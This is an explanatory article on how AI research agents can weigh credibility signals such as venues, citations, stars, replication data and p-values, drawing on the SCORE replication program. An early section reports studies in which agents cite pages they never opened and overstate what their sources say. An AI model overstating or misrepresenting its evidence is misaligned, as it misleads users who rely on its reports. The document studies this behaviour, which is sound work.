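# How AI research assistants should judge the credibility of code and papers they find

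## What credibility signals are and how much they can tell an AI agent

A research agent is an AI system that searches for papers or code, reads what it finds, and uses it in an answer or a program. Most pair a large language model with a search tool. People use them to review literature, answer technical questions and build software on published code, all of which require deciding which sources to trust. A credibility signal is anything an agent can observe about a source that might show whether its claims are true or its code works. Examples include a journal's name, a citation count, the stars (public bookmarks) on a code repository, and a set of tests that pass. Some signals are authority cues, such as a famous venue or a well-known author, which reflect a source's standing rather than its content. Authority cues arrive with the search results and take no extra work to read, while evidence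 from the content itself comes later, if at all.

### One request, from search to use

Suppose a user asks an agent for the best published method of finding duplicate patient records, with working code. The agent queries one or more databases, which return titles, abstracts, authors, dates and often citation counts. *SPAR* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a paper-search system in which a language model then reads each title and abstract and scores the paper's relevance from 0 to 1. The system keeps papers above a threshold, scores their references in the same way, and stops there because longer citation chains drift off topic. It then reranks the list by relevance, recency and "publication authority", which the model estimates from the venue's prestige and the authors' reputation. The agent has now made one judgment of credibility without reading past the abstracts.

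Reranking papers using prestige raised the share of relevant papers in the top five from 31% to 40% on one benchmark and from 15.9% to 16.6% on another. Both benchmarks label papers by their relevance to the query, so the gains show that prestige helps find papers on the topic but don't show whether those papers are correct.

Designers disagree about how much a paper's standing should count. The paper finder in *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for scientific agents, combines relevance with citation count and publication date. *OpenNovelty* (2026), an agent that checks whether a paper's ideas are new, ignores citations and venues when it filters candidates. Its designers reason that a highly relevant paper from last month may have no citations yet, and that a venue filter can exclude important preprints.

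The agent then has to read what it finds. *OpenResearcher* (2026) gives its agent separate tools for returning search snippets, opening a full page, and finding a passage within that page. An agent may have very little text to go on when it chooses what to open. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), the agent sees a 25-token snippet (a token is a word or part of one) before it decides whether to fetch a section of a document. Removing the snippet cut accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points across three collections, even though the agent then made more model calls. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find earlier papers that could inspire a given research project. The agents normally saw only titles and abstracts, and one picked its final list from titles alone. When the researchers allowed full reads, they capped the text at 12,000 characters, so the agent saw only about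 the first 41% of a typical paper's body. The extra text barely improved the agent's picks, but picking a promising paper is easier than finding out whether its results hold.

Agents often cite pages they haven't opened. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) measured what share of its cited pages each agent had opened. On 65 research questions, OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% and relied on snippets with a median length of 585 characters for the rest. For 45 of its 65 reports, it opened none of the cited pages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fetched 2%, though this may understate how much text the model received, because Anthropic's search tool returns page text in encrypted form that the researchers couldn't read. When the researchers supplied the full documents and an instruction to keep each claim within its evidence, the share of claims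 that materially overstated their sources fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Supplying only the documents or only the instruction reduced overstatement much less.

The agent selects again when it chooses which documents to cite in its answer. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 retrieved a median of 12 documents for each everyday question and cited about half as many. This selection also seems to favor sources with higher standing. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages agents cite come from higher-ranked web domains than their search results as a whole. The study uses the Tranco list as a measure of authority, though the list mainly tracks popularity.

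For the duplicate-records request, the only step left is to run the code. By then, the agent may have seen only the repository's front page, with its description, star count and list of files. Installing a package can itself execute its author's code, so a bad choice can do harm before the agent has tested anything. A user can delete a bad citation later, but no one can undo having run a program.

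### The questions inside "credible"

The ranking step mostly measures relevance, which is separate from credibility. Credibility covers several questions that need different evidence.

One credibility signal is whether the source exists, since language models sometimes produce web addresses for pages that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that such addresses made up 10.7% of those cited by two deep research agents, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. The rate was 13.3% for Google's agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's, most of whose dead links had once worked. Looking up a source almost completely settles whether it exists, but doesn't show whether its content is credible.

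A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The notice is usually separate from the paper, so an old copy on an author's website looks unchanged. The paper's citation count also still includes citations from before the retraction. To find out whether a paper has been retracted, an agent must therefore check a current record rather than rely on the text.

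Is the claim true? No lookup answers that. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) separates three checks that researchers have long confused:

- *Reproducibility*: the same analysis on the same data gives the reported result.
- *Robustness*: other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result.
- *Replicability*: the same question, asked of new data, gives a similar result.

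Suppose a study reports that pupils who sleep longer score higher in mathematics. To reproduce it, an agent runs the original script on the original data and compares the results with the published numbers. If someone mistyped half the test scores, the study will still reproduce, because the mistake is in the data. To test robustness, the agent might adjust for age differently or drop pupils with missing records. An agent with the data and code can attempt both checks, but replication requires data from new pupils, which may not exist yet. The Center for Open Science calls a finding credible when its methods, precision and control of bias make it worth taking seriously, and warns that a credible finding is not necessarily true.

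Code that works is not necessarily safe to run. A program can do everything its documentation promises and also send the user's passwords to a stranger. Passing tests are some evidence that code works, but almost none that it is safe. Popularity is only indirect evidence of either. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) is motivated by the concern that attackers can inflate popularity figures to spread malicious packages.

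### How far one signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule fixes how much an agent should learn from a signal. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a source holds up divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\text{odds after the signal} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is how often the signal appears on sources that hold up, divided by how often it appears on sources that do not. The odds before the agent sees the signal come from the base rate, the share of sources of that kind that hold up.

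The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 tested papers replicated. With that as the base rate, the odds that a paper is sound are 0.49/0.51, or 0.96. A hypothetical badge that appears on 60% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, so finding it raises the odds to 1.44 and the probability to 59%. If the badge is missing, the ratio is 0.40/0.60 and the probability drops to 39%. To get from 49% to 90%, an agent would need a likelihood ratio of about 9.4, or six independent signals as strong as the badge. The base rate matters just as much, since in a field where one paper in ten is sound, the same badge raises the probability from 10% to only 14%.

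A second signal of the same strength raises the odds to 2.16 and the probability to 68%, provided that the two signals are independent among sound papers and also among unsound ones. If the second only repeats the first, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 59%. Most real pairs fall between these two cases. Suppose that among papers with the badge, 66% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones have high citation counts. A high citation count then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the probability from 59% to 61%.

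Venue, citations and author fame overlap. Well-known authors attract readers, some of whom go on to cite their papers. A selective venue also attracts readers, and being accepted there helps make an author well known. Some measures of authors and venues are themselves computed from citations. The h-index, a common score for authors and journals, is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each.

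The ranking formula in *SurveyAgent-HKA* (Bao, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes survey articles, shows how easily a designer can count the same thing twice. Its academic impact score gives a weight of 0.5 to citations, 0.3 to author influence and 0.2 to the venue's h-index. Its "recent popularity" score multiplies the citations of the past three years by the logarithm of all citations. The final order averages a paper's ranks on impact, popularity and relevance, so two of the three ranks depend on citations. That may be a fair way to find the papers a survey has to mention, but it would mislead an agent trying to judge whether a paper's findings are true. If the agent treated venue, citations and fame as three independent signals, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, its confidence would rise from 49% to 76%, when the right figure might be little above 59%.

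Language models make a cruder version of this mistake. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse that preference, even though a repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it adds no new evidence.

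### Scoring an agent's confidence

Some agents already report a probability. The prompt in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) requires a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer. These numbers are useful only if the agent is calibrated, which means its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% confidence are correct.

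The Brier score measures how good a set of forecasts is. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim holds up and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. If the agent gives the paper with the badge a 59% chance of replicating and the paper replicates, the forecast scores (0.59 − 1)², or 0.168. If the replication fails, it scores 0.59², or 0.348. An agent that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

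An agent can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell one paper from another. If it gives every paper the base rate of 49%, its Brier score is 0.250. An agent that uses the badge exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes averages 0.240, which illustrates how little one weak signal helps. Overconfidence has a much larger effect. An agent that says 90% whenever it sees the badge averages 0.34 on those papers, worse than the 0.25 it would get by ignoring the badge and saying 50%.

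### Why some signals stop working

This arithmetic assumes that the badge keeps appearing on 60% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, which depends on who can obtain it. Economists have studied this problem in hiring. Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, notes that a worker's ability may stay hidden for a while even after they start, and that employers rely on imperfect indicators such as education.

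Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such an indicator can be informative. In the simplest version, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2. Education doesn't change their output, but reaching level *y* costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay below the threshold if 2 − *y\** < 1, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive workers reach it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, but only because the signal costs more for the less productive workers.

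Shen and Sood apply the same reasoning to code repositories, where sellers offer stars cheaply in bulk. They add that people can discount stars without knowing what fake ones cost, as long as they have come across highly starred projects that turned out to be poor. An agent that starts every task afresh can't build up this experience as a working developer does, so it has to rely on what it learned in training.

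Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more that decisions depend on an indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. Suppose researchers with weak papers learn that agents rank by the badge, and the share of unsound papers that have one climbs from 40% to 55%, while the share of sound papers that have one stays at 60%. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.09, and a badge now raises the probability that a paper is sound only from 49% to 51%. If the share of unsound papers with a badge also reaches 60%, the badge no longer helps an agent tell sound papers from unsound ones.

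The common signals differ widely in what a fake costs. The order below, from cheapest to dearest, is approximate.

| Signal | What a fake takes | What a genuine one bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Repository description, badges, citation file | A few minutes of typing | How carefully the author documents the work |
| Affiliation or venue printed on the paper itself | Typing, if nobody checks it against an outside record | Where the work comes from |
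| Stars and download counts | A small payment or a short script | Attention from developers |
| Citation count | Cooperating authors, or a batch of filler papers | Attention from researchers |
| Acceptance listed in the venue's own records | Getting weak work past reviewers | The opinion of a few experts |
| An author's long publication record | Years of work, or a stolen name | The quality of earlier work |
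| Data and code that give the reported numbers | Fabricated data that fit the paper | Reproducibility |
| Replication by an unconnected team | Collusion between teams | Whether the claim is true |

How hard a signal is to fake depends partly on where the agent looks. Anyone can type a famous conference's name into a PDF, but an entry in that conference's published proceedings is hard to forge, and the agent can check for one with a single extra lookup. A signal that is hard to fake may still not be good evidence for what the agent wants to know. Reviewers at selective venues seldom rerun the code, so even a genuine acceptance is weak evidence that the duplicate-records program will run.

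## SCORE: whether citations, journals and forecasters predict replication

The badge in the arithmetic above is hypothetical. To measure the likelihood ratio of a real signal, researchers need many papers whose claims have been retested on new data. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded such a collection through its Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) program, which began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. DARPA wanted to find automatic indicators of credibility because replications are slow and expensive. According to the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the replications, 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in social and behavioral fields such as psychology, economics, education and criminology.

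### Half of the papers replicated

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported the replications. The program made 1,500 of the papers eligible. Teams started on 198 and finished 164, and which ones they attempted depended partly on cost and on who had the right skills. They collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors hadn't used. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. The samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

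A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% succeeded (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%), which is the base rate used earlier. About 10% found a significant result with an opposing pattern, and 40% found no significant effect. The median effect size fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10, where r is a correlation running from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring r gives the share of variation in one variable that another explains, so the typical effect went from explaining about 6% of the variation to about 1%.

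The base rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which favors success because every original result was positive. An agent that starts from 49% is therefore choosing one definition, though a common one. Knowing a paper's field helps little. Rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 education papers had a completed replication, and differences this large could easily arise by chance.

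The papers are also old. The Center for Open Science points out that many journals now require authors to share data and code, so newer papers may do better. Nobody has yet repeated the exercise on newer papers at this scale.

### How little the measures agree

*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) compared SCORE's measures of reproducibility, robustness and replicability. The three correlations between them were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, whereas all three would tend to be positive if credibility were a single quality. The correlation between robustness and reproducibility is unreliable, because whether a paper reproduced partly determined whether anyone tested its robustness. Education had the highest replication rate of any field and the lowest reproducibility rate, while economics had the lowest replication rate and nearly the highest reproducibility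 rate.

The researchers then compared the three repeatability measures with other potential indicators of credibility. Ignoring sign, the correlations had a median of 0.08 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55. Predictions by people and machines had a higher median correlation with actual replication, 0.23, and ranged from −0.10 to 0.47.

Converting these figures to likelihood ratios shows what they are worth to an agent. Suppose that half of all papers carry some signal, that half of all papers replicate, and that the two correlate at r. The signal then appears on a share (1 + r)/2 of the papers that replicate and (1 − r)/2 of those that don't, so

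$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1 + r}{1 - r}$$

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the signal, starting from 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Median for other indicators | 1.17 | 53% |
| 0.23 | Median for predictions | 1.60 | 61% |
| 0.47 | Best prediction | 2.77 | 73% |
| 0.55 | Strongest other indicator | 3.44 | 77% |

The hypothetical badge, with its ratio of 1.5, was stronger than the median indicator in SCORE.

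Noise in replication outcomes may explain part of this weakness. A sound finding can fail to replicate through bad luck or because the new study differed in some way that mattered, and a false one can succeed by chance. If such errors are unrelated to the signal, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between replication outcomes and the truth. The correlation between outcomes and the truth is unknown, but the median correlation between any two of the 13 definitions of success, 0.51, gives a rough idea of how noisy outcomes are. If outcomes tracked the truth no better than that, a typical indicator's observed correlation of 0.08 would imply a true correlation of 0.16. The indicator would still be weak, raising the probability to 57% instead of 53%.

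Because of sampling error, a correlation of 0.08 measured across 164 papers is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.23. An agent searching the open web will also find papers both from respected journals and from journals that print anything for a fee. SCORE drew its papers from well-known journals, so its correlations can't show how much better the respected ones are.

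### Citations, journals and authors

The median of 0.08 pools many indicators, so it doesn't show how any one of them performs. Several other studies have tested the authority cues directly. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, compared citations and impact factor (roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive) with three marks of quality in behavioral and brain science. The first was accuracy of reporting, which they checked across 45,144 articles using software that recalculates p-values from a paper's other statistics and flags mismatches. The second was how strongly the reported data supported each result. The third was replication, for which they had 190 studies from eight earlier projects, and 42% of those studies had replicated.

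Citations and impact factor predicted all of this weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Dougherty and Horne also cite two earlier studies, in social psychology and cognitive neuroscience, which found that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish studies with lower statistical power (a correlation of about −0.42). A study with low power has too little data to detect its effect reliably.

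One reason may be that acceptance is partly luck. Dougherty and Horne describe an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two panels independently reviewed the same random sample of submissions. The organizers estimated that 60% of decisions were arbitrary, on a scale where a purely random process would score 78%. For an agent looking for code, this is more relevant than the evidence from psychology journals, and it suggests that acceptance at a famous conference is not strong evidence of a paper's credibility.

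Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. For comparison, an average paper in *Nature* or *Science* at the time received about 40 a year, and one in the top psychology journals received three to six. On this evidence, an agent that ranks papers by citations would tend to put those that fail to replicate first.

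Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting. Their data can't test this directly, but it would explain why the negative relationship between citations and replication shows up in elite journals. If a paper can get into such a journal by being either very solid or very surprising, the surprising papers that get in will on average be less solid, even if surprise and solidity are unrelated among all papers written. Surprising papers also attract citations. If this is the mechanism, the relationship may not hold outside elite journals.

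The pattern doesn't hold everywhere within these fields, either. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that in the psychology project alone, the citation gap is small and not statistically significant. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) found citations unrelated to estimated replicability in 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals. The studies disagree about whether high citation counts are a warning sign, but none of the three supports treating them as a sign that a finding will replicate. The safest likelihood ratio for an agent to assign to high citation counts in these fields is about 1.

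Other fields may differ. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that computer models whose results others could reproduce earned about 30% more citations between 2013 and 2020 than models whose results they couldn't. That study measures reproducibility, and other researchers can build on a model that runs and then cite it. Something similar could be true of software.

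Citation counts also change slowly after a paper fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after a failed replication appeared, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found an average decline of 14% over 14 years. The two results conflict on whether citations fall, but the difference hardly matters to an agent. Even with a 14% decline, a paper that would have received another 1,000 citations still receives about 860 and looks almost as well supported as before, so an agent has to search for failed replications directly.

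The main evidence about authors comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that papers scored higher for replicability when their authors had published more and had a larger citation impact. The prestige of an author's university made no difference, and papers with more media attention scored lower. This suggests that an agent should ignore an author's affiliation and give some weight to their record.

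Wu and colleagues used a machine-learning model to estimate each of the 14,126 papers' chance of replicating from its text, and didn't run replications themselves. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) found duplicate papers in the model's training data, and found that its scores also track language style. Experienced authors may simply write in a way that the model scores highly, so author record, the most promising of these cues, also has the weakest support. The same objection applies to the null results for university prestige and citations, though other studies found similar results for citations using real replications.

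### Forecasts by people

SCORE also tested whether people who read a paper can predict whether its claims will replicate. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys with rewards for accuracy and then traded contracts that paid out if a claim replicated. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a 70% chance of replication. In the repliCATS project, participants judged a claim, discussed it in small groups, and judged it again. A formula then combined their answers. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset covers 4,000 claims and includes 38 such formulas.

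*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both methods against 37 replications. One measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen paper that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76.

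The best-known accuracies from this work, 76% and 78%, come from the best-performing version of each method. The medians were 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The Center for Open Science's summary and Mody and colleagues disagree about which method scored 76% and which scored 78%. The medians are fairer because the best of dozens of formulas tried on 37 cases will do well partly by luck. With so few cases, the gaps between the methods also mean little, since 76% is 28 correct out of 37 and 78% is 29. The 73% for Replication Markets is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57% to 85%.

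Earlier prediction markets give some support to the middle of that range. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* pooled four forecasting studies with 103 findings, and both surveys and markets correlated above 0.5 with the outcomes. In *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study*, Forsell and colleagues (2019) report that markets correctly predicted 75% of 24 replications. If a method is right 73% of the time on both sound and unsound papers, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.73/0.27, or 2.7. That is far higher than the evidence supports for any authority cue in the previous section, and it suggests that papers contain signs of their own reliability that careful readers can find.

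### Machines that learned from experts

Three teams built automatic forecasters for SCORE. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The systems were built before large language models were widely used, and they worked quite differently from a current research agent.

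Synthetic Markets, from Pennsylvania State University, is a prediction market whose traders are simple programs. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe how a market of this type works. Software first reduces each claim to 41 features, which cover the paper's statistics, authors, venue and funding, among other things. Each trader represents one past study and specializes in one kind of contract, "will replicate" or "will not replicate", according to that study. It buys when the new claim's features fall close enough to those of its own study. After each trade, a formula resets the price of a "will replicate" contract:

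$$p = \frac{e^{q_R/b}}{e^{q_R/b} + e^{q_N/b}}$$

Here *q_R* and *q_N* are the numbers of "will replicate" and "will not replicate" contracts sold so far, and *b* controls how slowly the price moves. With *b* = 100, the first ten purchases of "will replicate" raise the price from 0.50 to about 0.52. Training keeps the traders that make money and adds copies of them with small mutations. The final price roughly reflects whether the past studies most similar to the new one replicated.

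The other systems were MACROSCORE, from the University of Southern California, and A+, from TwoSix Technologies. Across the three projects, the methods also included knowledge graphs, semantic parsing and interpretable feature-based models. A knowledge graph stores facts as links, for example from a paper to its authors and from them to their other papers, so software can use information about one paper to judge another. Semantic parsing converts sentences into structured statements, which lets a program connect a claim to the evidence offered for it. An interpretable feature-based model combines measurable properties of a paper in a way a person can inspect.

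Rajtmajer and colleagues designed the systems to predict what experts would say about a claim. This was practical because SCORE had expert judgments on thousands of claims and replication outcomes for very few. But it limited what the systems could learn. Suppose expert forecasts correlate at 0.4 with replication, and a machine's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with the experts'. If the machine's only information about replication comes from the experts' forecasts, its own forecasts will correlate with replication at only about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

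A system trained to match experts' judgments also learns their mistakes. If the experts overrate papers by famous authors, the system will too, and its developers will mistake its agreement with the experts for success. SCORE's systems roughly matched the spread of human judgments but failed to predict replication outcomes. Anyone who trains an AI agent on people's ratings of sources faces the same risk.

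Training on real outcomes didn't fix the problem for the bot market. Chakravorti and colleagues trained their traders on 402 completed replications, 252 of them in psychology, and tested them on 30 others. The bots priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every one would replicate. Seventeen did, so the bots were right 57% of the time. The 41 features include many of the signals an agent sees in search results, so this was also a small test of those signals in combination, and they barely distinguished one paper from another.

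In April 2023, 97 researchers then traded alongside the bots in 12-hour online markets in six fields. Each person had $25 to invest in each market, while each bot had $500. For 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, a separate market had only human traders, so bot-only, human-only and mixed markets can be compared. The figures below are based on the final prices.

| Market | Correct out of 15 | Average error | Brier score |
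|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 8 | 0.48 | 0.262 |
| People and bots | 7 | 0.45 | 0.258 |
| People only | 9 | 0.44 | 0.244 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets mostly match or beat bot markets, which is true of the average error in four of the six fields. But over all 30 claims, the hybrid market predicted 16 correctly, one fewer than the bots alone. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.246 against 0.249 for the bots, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250. People alone did best in psychology and worst in sociology, but each field had only five claims, so those differences may be chance. The experiment gives little support for combining people and bots, and its human experts did much worse than the headline accuracy of 76% to 78% would suggest.

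### A contest with newer AI

SCORE's own forecasters worked too early to use language models. The Center for Open Science later ran an open contest to predict SCORE's replication results while most of them were still private. The Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) explains that teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automatic method, including language models and agents. Ten teams entered the first round, which covered 132 claims, and none beat a Brier score of 0.25.

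In the second round, 15 teams could also train on the first round's outcomes. The Center for Open Science reported that every team's best entry beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second, and median AUC from 0.53 to 0.66. People achieved a higher AUC, 0.76, though on a different set of claims. In April 2026, between the second and third rounds, the center's director, Brian Nosek, told Brown (2026) that machines might overtake people in the next round or might have hit a ceiling (*A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*).

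The third round used 41 claims from a separate project on health behavior, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The forecasts were still informative, since 61% of the highest-scored claims replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest-scored. In the second round, the figures were 78% and 33%. Much of the decline came from poor calibration. Teams had learned from claims that replicated 52% to 55% of the time, but the health claims replicated only 46% of the time, and the most confident forecasts were much too high. The Center for Open Science cautions that 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions about this.

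The drop is still what one would expect when a forecaster applies one field's base rate to another. Health behavior is close to the fields SCORE covered, but SCORE replicated no computer science papers, so its 49% can't serve as the base rate in the search for a program that finds duplicate patient records.

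## Predicting replication from a study's reported p-value

Traders in prediction markets like SCORE's can draw on the whole paper and on what they know of its field. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast each replication using only the p-value of the original result and an estimate of how large true effects tend to be in its field, and did about as well as earlier markets. An agent can read a p-value without knowing who wrote the paper or where it appeared.

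### What a p-value measures

Suppose a study finds that pupils who sleep longer score 4 points higher in mathematics, with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical gap between an estimate and the truth that results from testing only some pupils. This estimate is 2 standard errors from zero. If sleep made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, about 4.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.046. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, which means the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to 2.58 standard errors, and 0.005 to 2.81.

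Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that a result with p = 0.05 is only about three times as likely if the effect is real as if there is no effect. If one in ten of the ideas researchers test were true, an effect with p = 0.05 would have about a 25% chance of being real, not 95%.

### From a p-value to a chance of replication

Vu and Faridani start from a model of how a published result comes about:

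1. Each study has a true effect, *z*, measured in standard errors. Some fields have many large true effects and others have mostly small ones.
2. The study's estimate is the true effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.
3. A journal publishes the study with a probability that depends on how far the estimate is from zero.

A replication of the same size then produces a new estimate, with the same true effect and fresh noise. It succeeds if the new estimate is significant and in the same direction as the original. Vu and Faridani call the chance of success, for a published result with a given p-value, its predictive power:

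$$r(p) = \frac{\int \left[1 - \Phi(1.96 - z)\right]\varphi(c_p - z)\,\tilde{\pi}(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c_p - z)\,\tilde{\pi}(z)\,dz}$$

The term in square brackets is the chance that a replication succeeds if the true effect is *z*, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other two terms weight each possible true effect. One, π̃(*z*), is how common effects of that size are in the field, with positive and negative effects treated alike. The other, φ(*c_p* − *z*), is the height of the normal curve and measures how easily an effect of *z* produces the reported estimate, which is *c_p* standard errors from zero. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1, so predictive power is a weighted average of the chances of success.

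In a hypothetical field, half of all true effects are zero and half are 2.8 standard errors from zero. An effect of 2.8 standard errors gives a study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of reaching significance. *How large should the next study be?* (van Zwet and Goodman, 2022) explains that 2.8 is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84 for 80% power.

Suppose a paper in this field reports p = 0.05. If the effect is real, the estimate fell 0.84 standard errors below the truth, where the height of the normal curve is 0.280. If the effect is zero, the height is 0.058, which doubles to 0.117 because the noise could have gone in either direction. The odds of a real effect are therefore 2.4 to 1, or 71%. A replication succeeds 80% of the time if the effect is real and 2.5% of the time if it is zero, so the chance of replication is 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.025, or about 0.57. At p =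 0.005, the odds of a real effect rise to about 26 to 1 and the chance of replication to about 0.77. That chance can't exceed 0.80 in this field at any p-value, because studies of real effects have only 80% power.

### Why publication bias drops out

The formula has no term for the journal's choice in step 3. Suppose 1,000 studies in the invented field obtain p = 0.05, and 706 of them have real effects while 294 don't. If journals publish only one in ten, about 71 studies with real effects and 29 without will appear in print, the same mix as before. Publication bias changes how many results with p = 0.05 get published, but not how likely each one is to replicate. An agent that knows the p-value therefore doesn't need to guess how selective the journal was.

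The formula depends on journals treating results with the same p-value alike. If editors prefer surprising results, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect, and surprising results are less often true, a smaller share of published results will be true than the formula implies.

### The winner's curse

Significant results also tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. Suppose the true effect is 1 standard error from zero. A study will get a significant result in the right direction only about 17% of the time, and its estimate will then be at least 1.96 times too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The estimates are unbiased across all studies, but selecting the significant ones mostly picks studies in which noise inflated the estimate.

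van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured this in 23,747 medical trials. They estimate the median power at just 13%, and find that a result at the 5% threshold overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7 on average. If such a trial reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points, an agent should expect the real benefit to be nearer 3. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that the relative exaggeration shrinks as power grows, so an agent should discount small studies most.

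### Estimates for real fields

To use the formula, Vu and Faridani needed the distribution of true effects in each field. They estimated it from the original studies in three replication projects, which covered 18 economics experiments, 73 psychology findings, and 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. Publication bias distorts the sample of published results, so they corrected for it at this stage. van Zwet and Goodman had earlier drawn a similar curve for medicine from about 46,000 studies. Yang, van Zwet and colleagues (2024) drew one for ecology and evolution in *A large-scale in silico replication of ecological and evolutionary studies*.

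| Field | Chance of replication at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.01 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 0.00005 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% | 0.0001 |
| Medicine | 29% | 44% | About 0.0001 |
| Ecology and evolution | 38% | 56% | Between 0.001 and 0.0001 |

The figures for ecology and evolution are upper bounds, because Yang and colleagues assumed no publication bias when they estimated the true effects.

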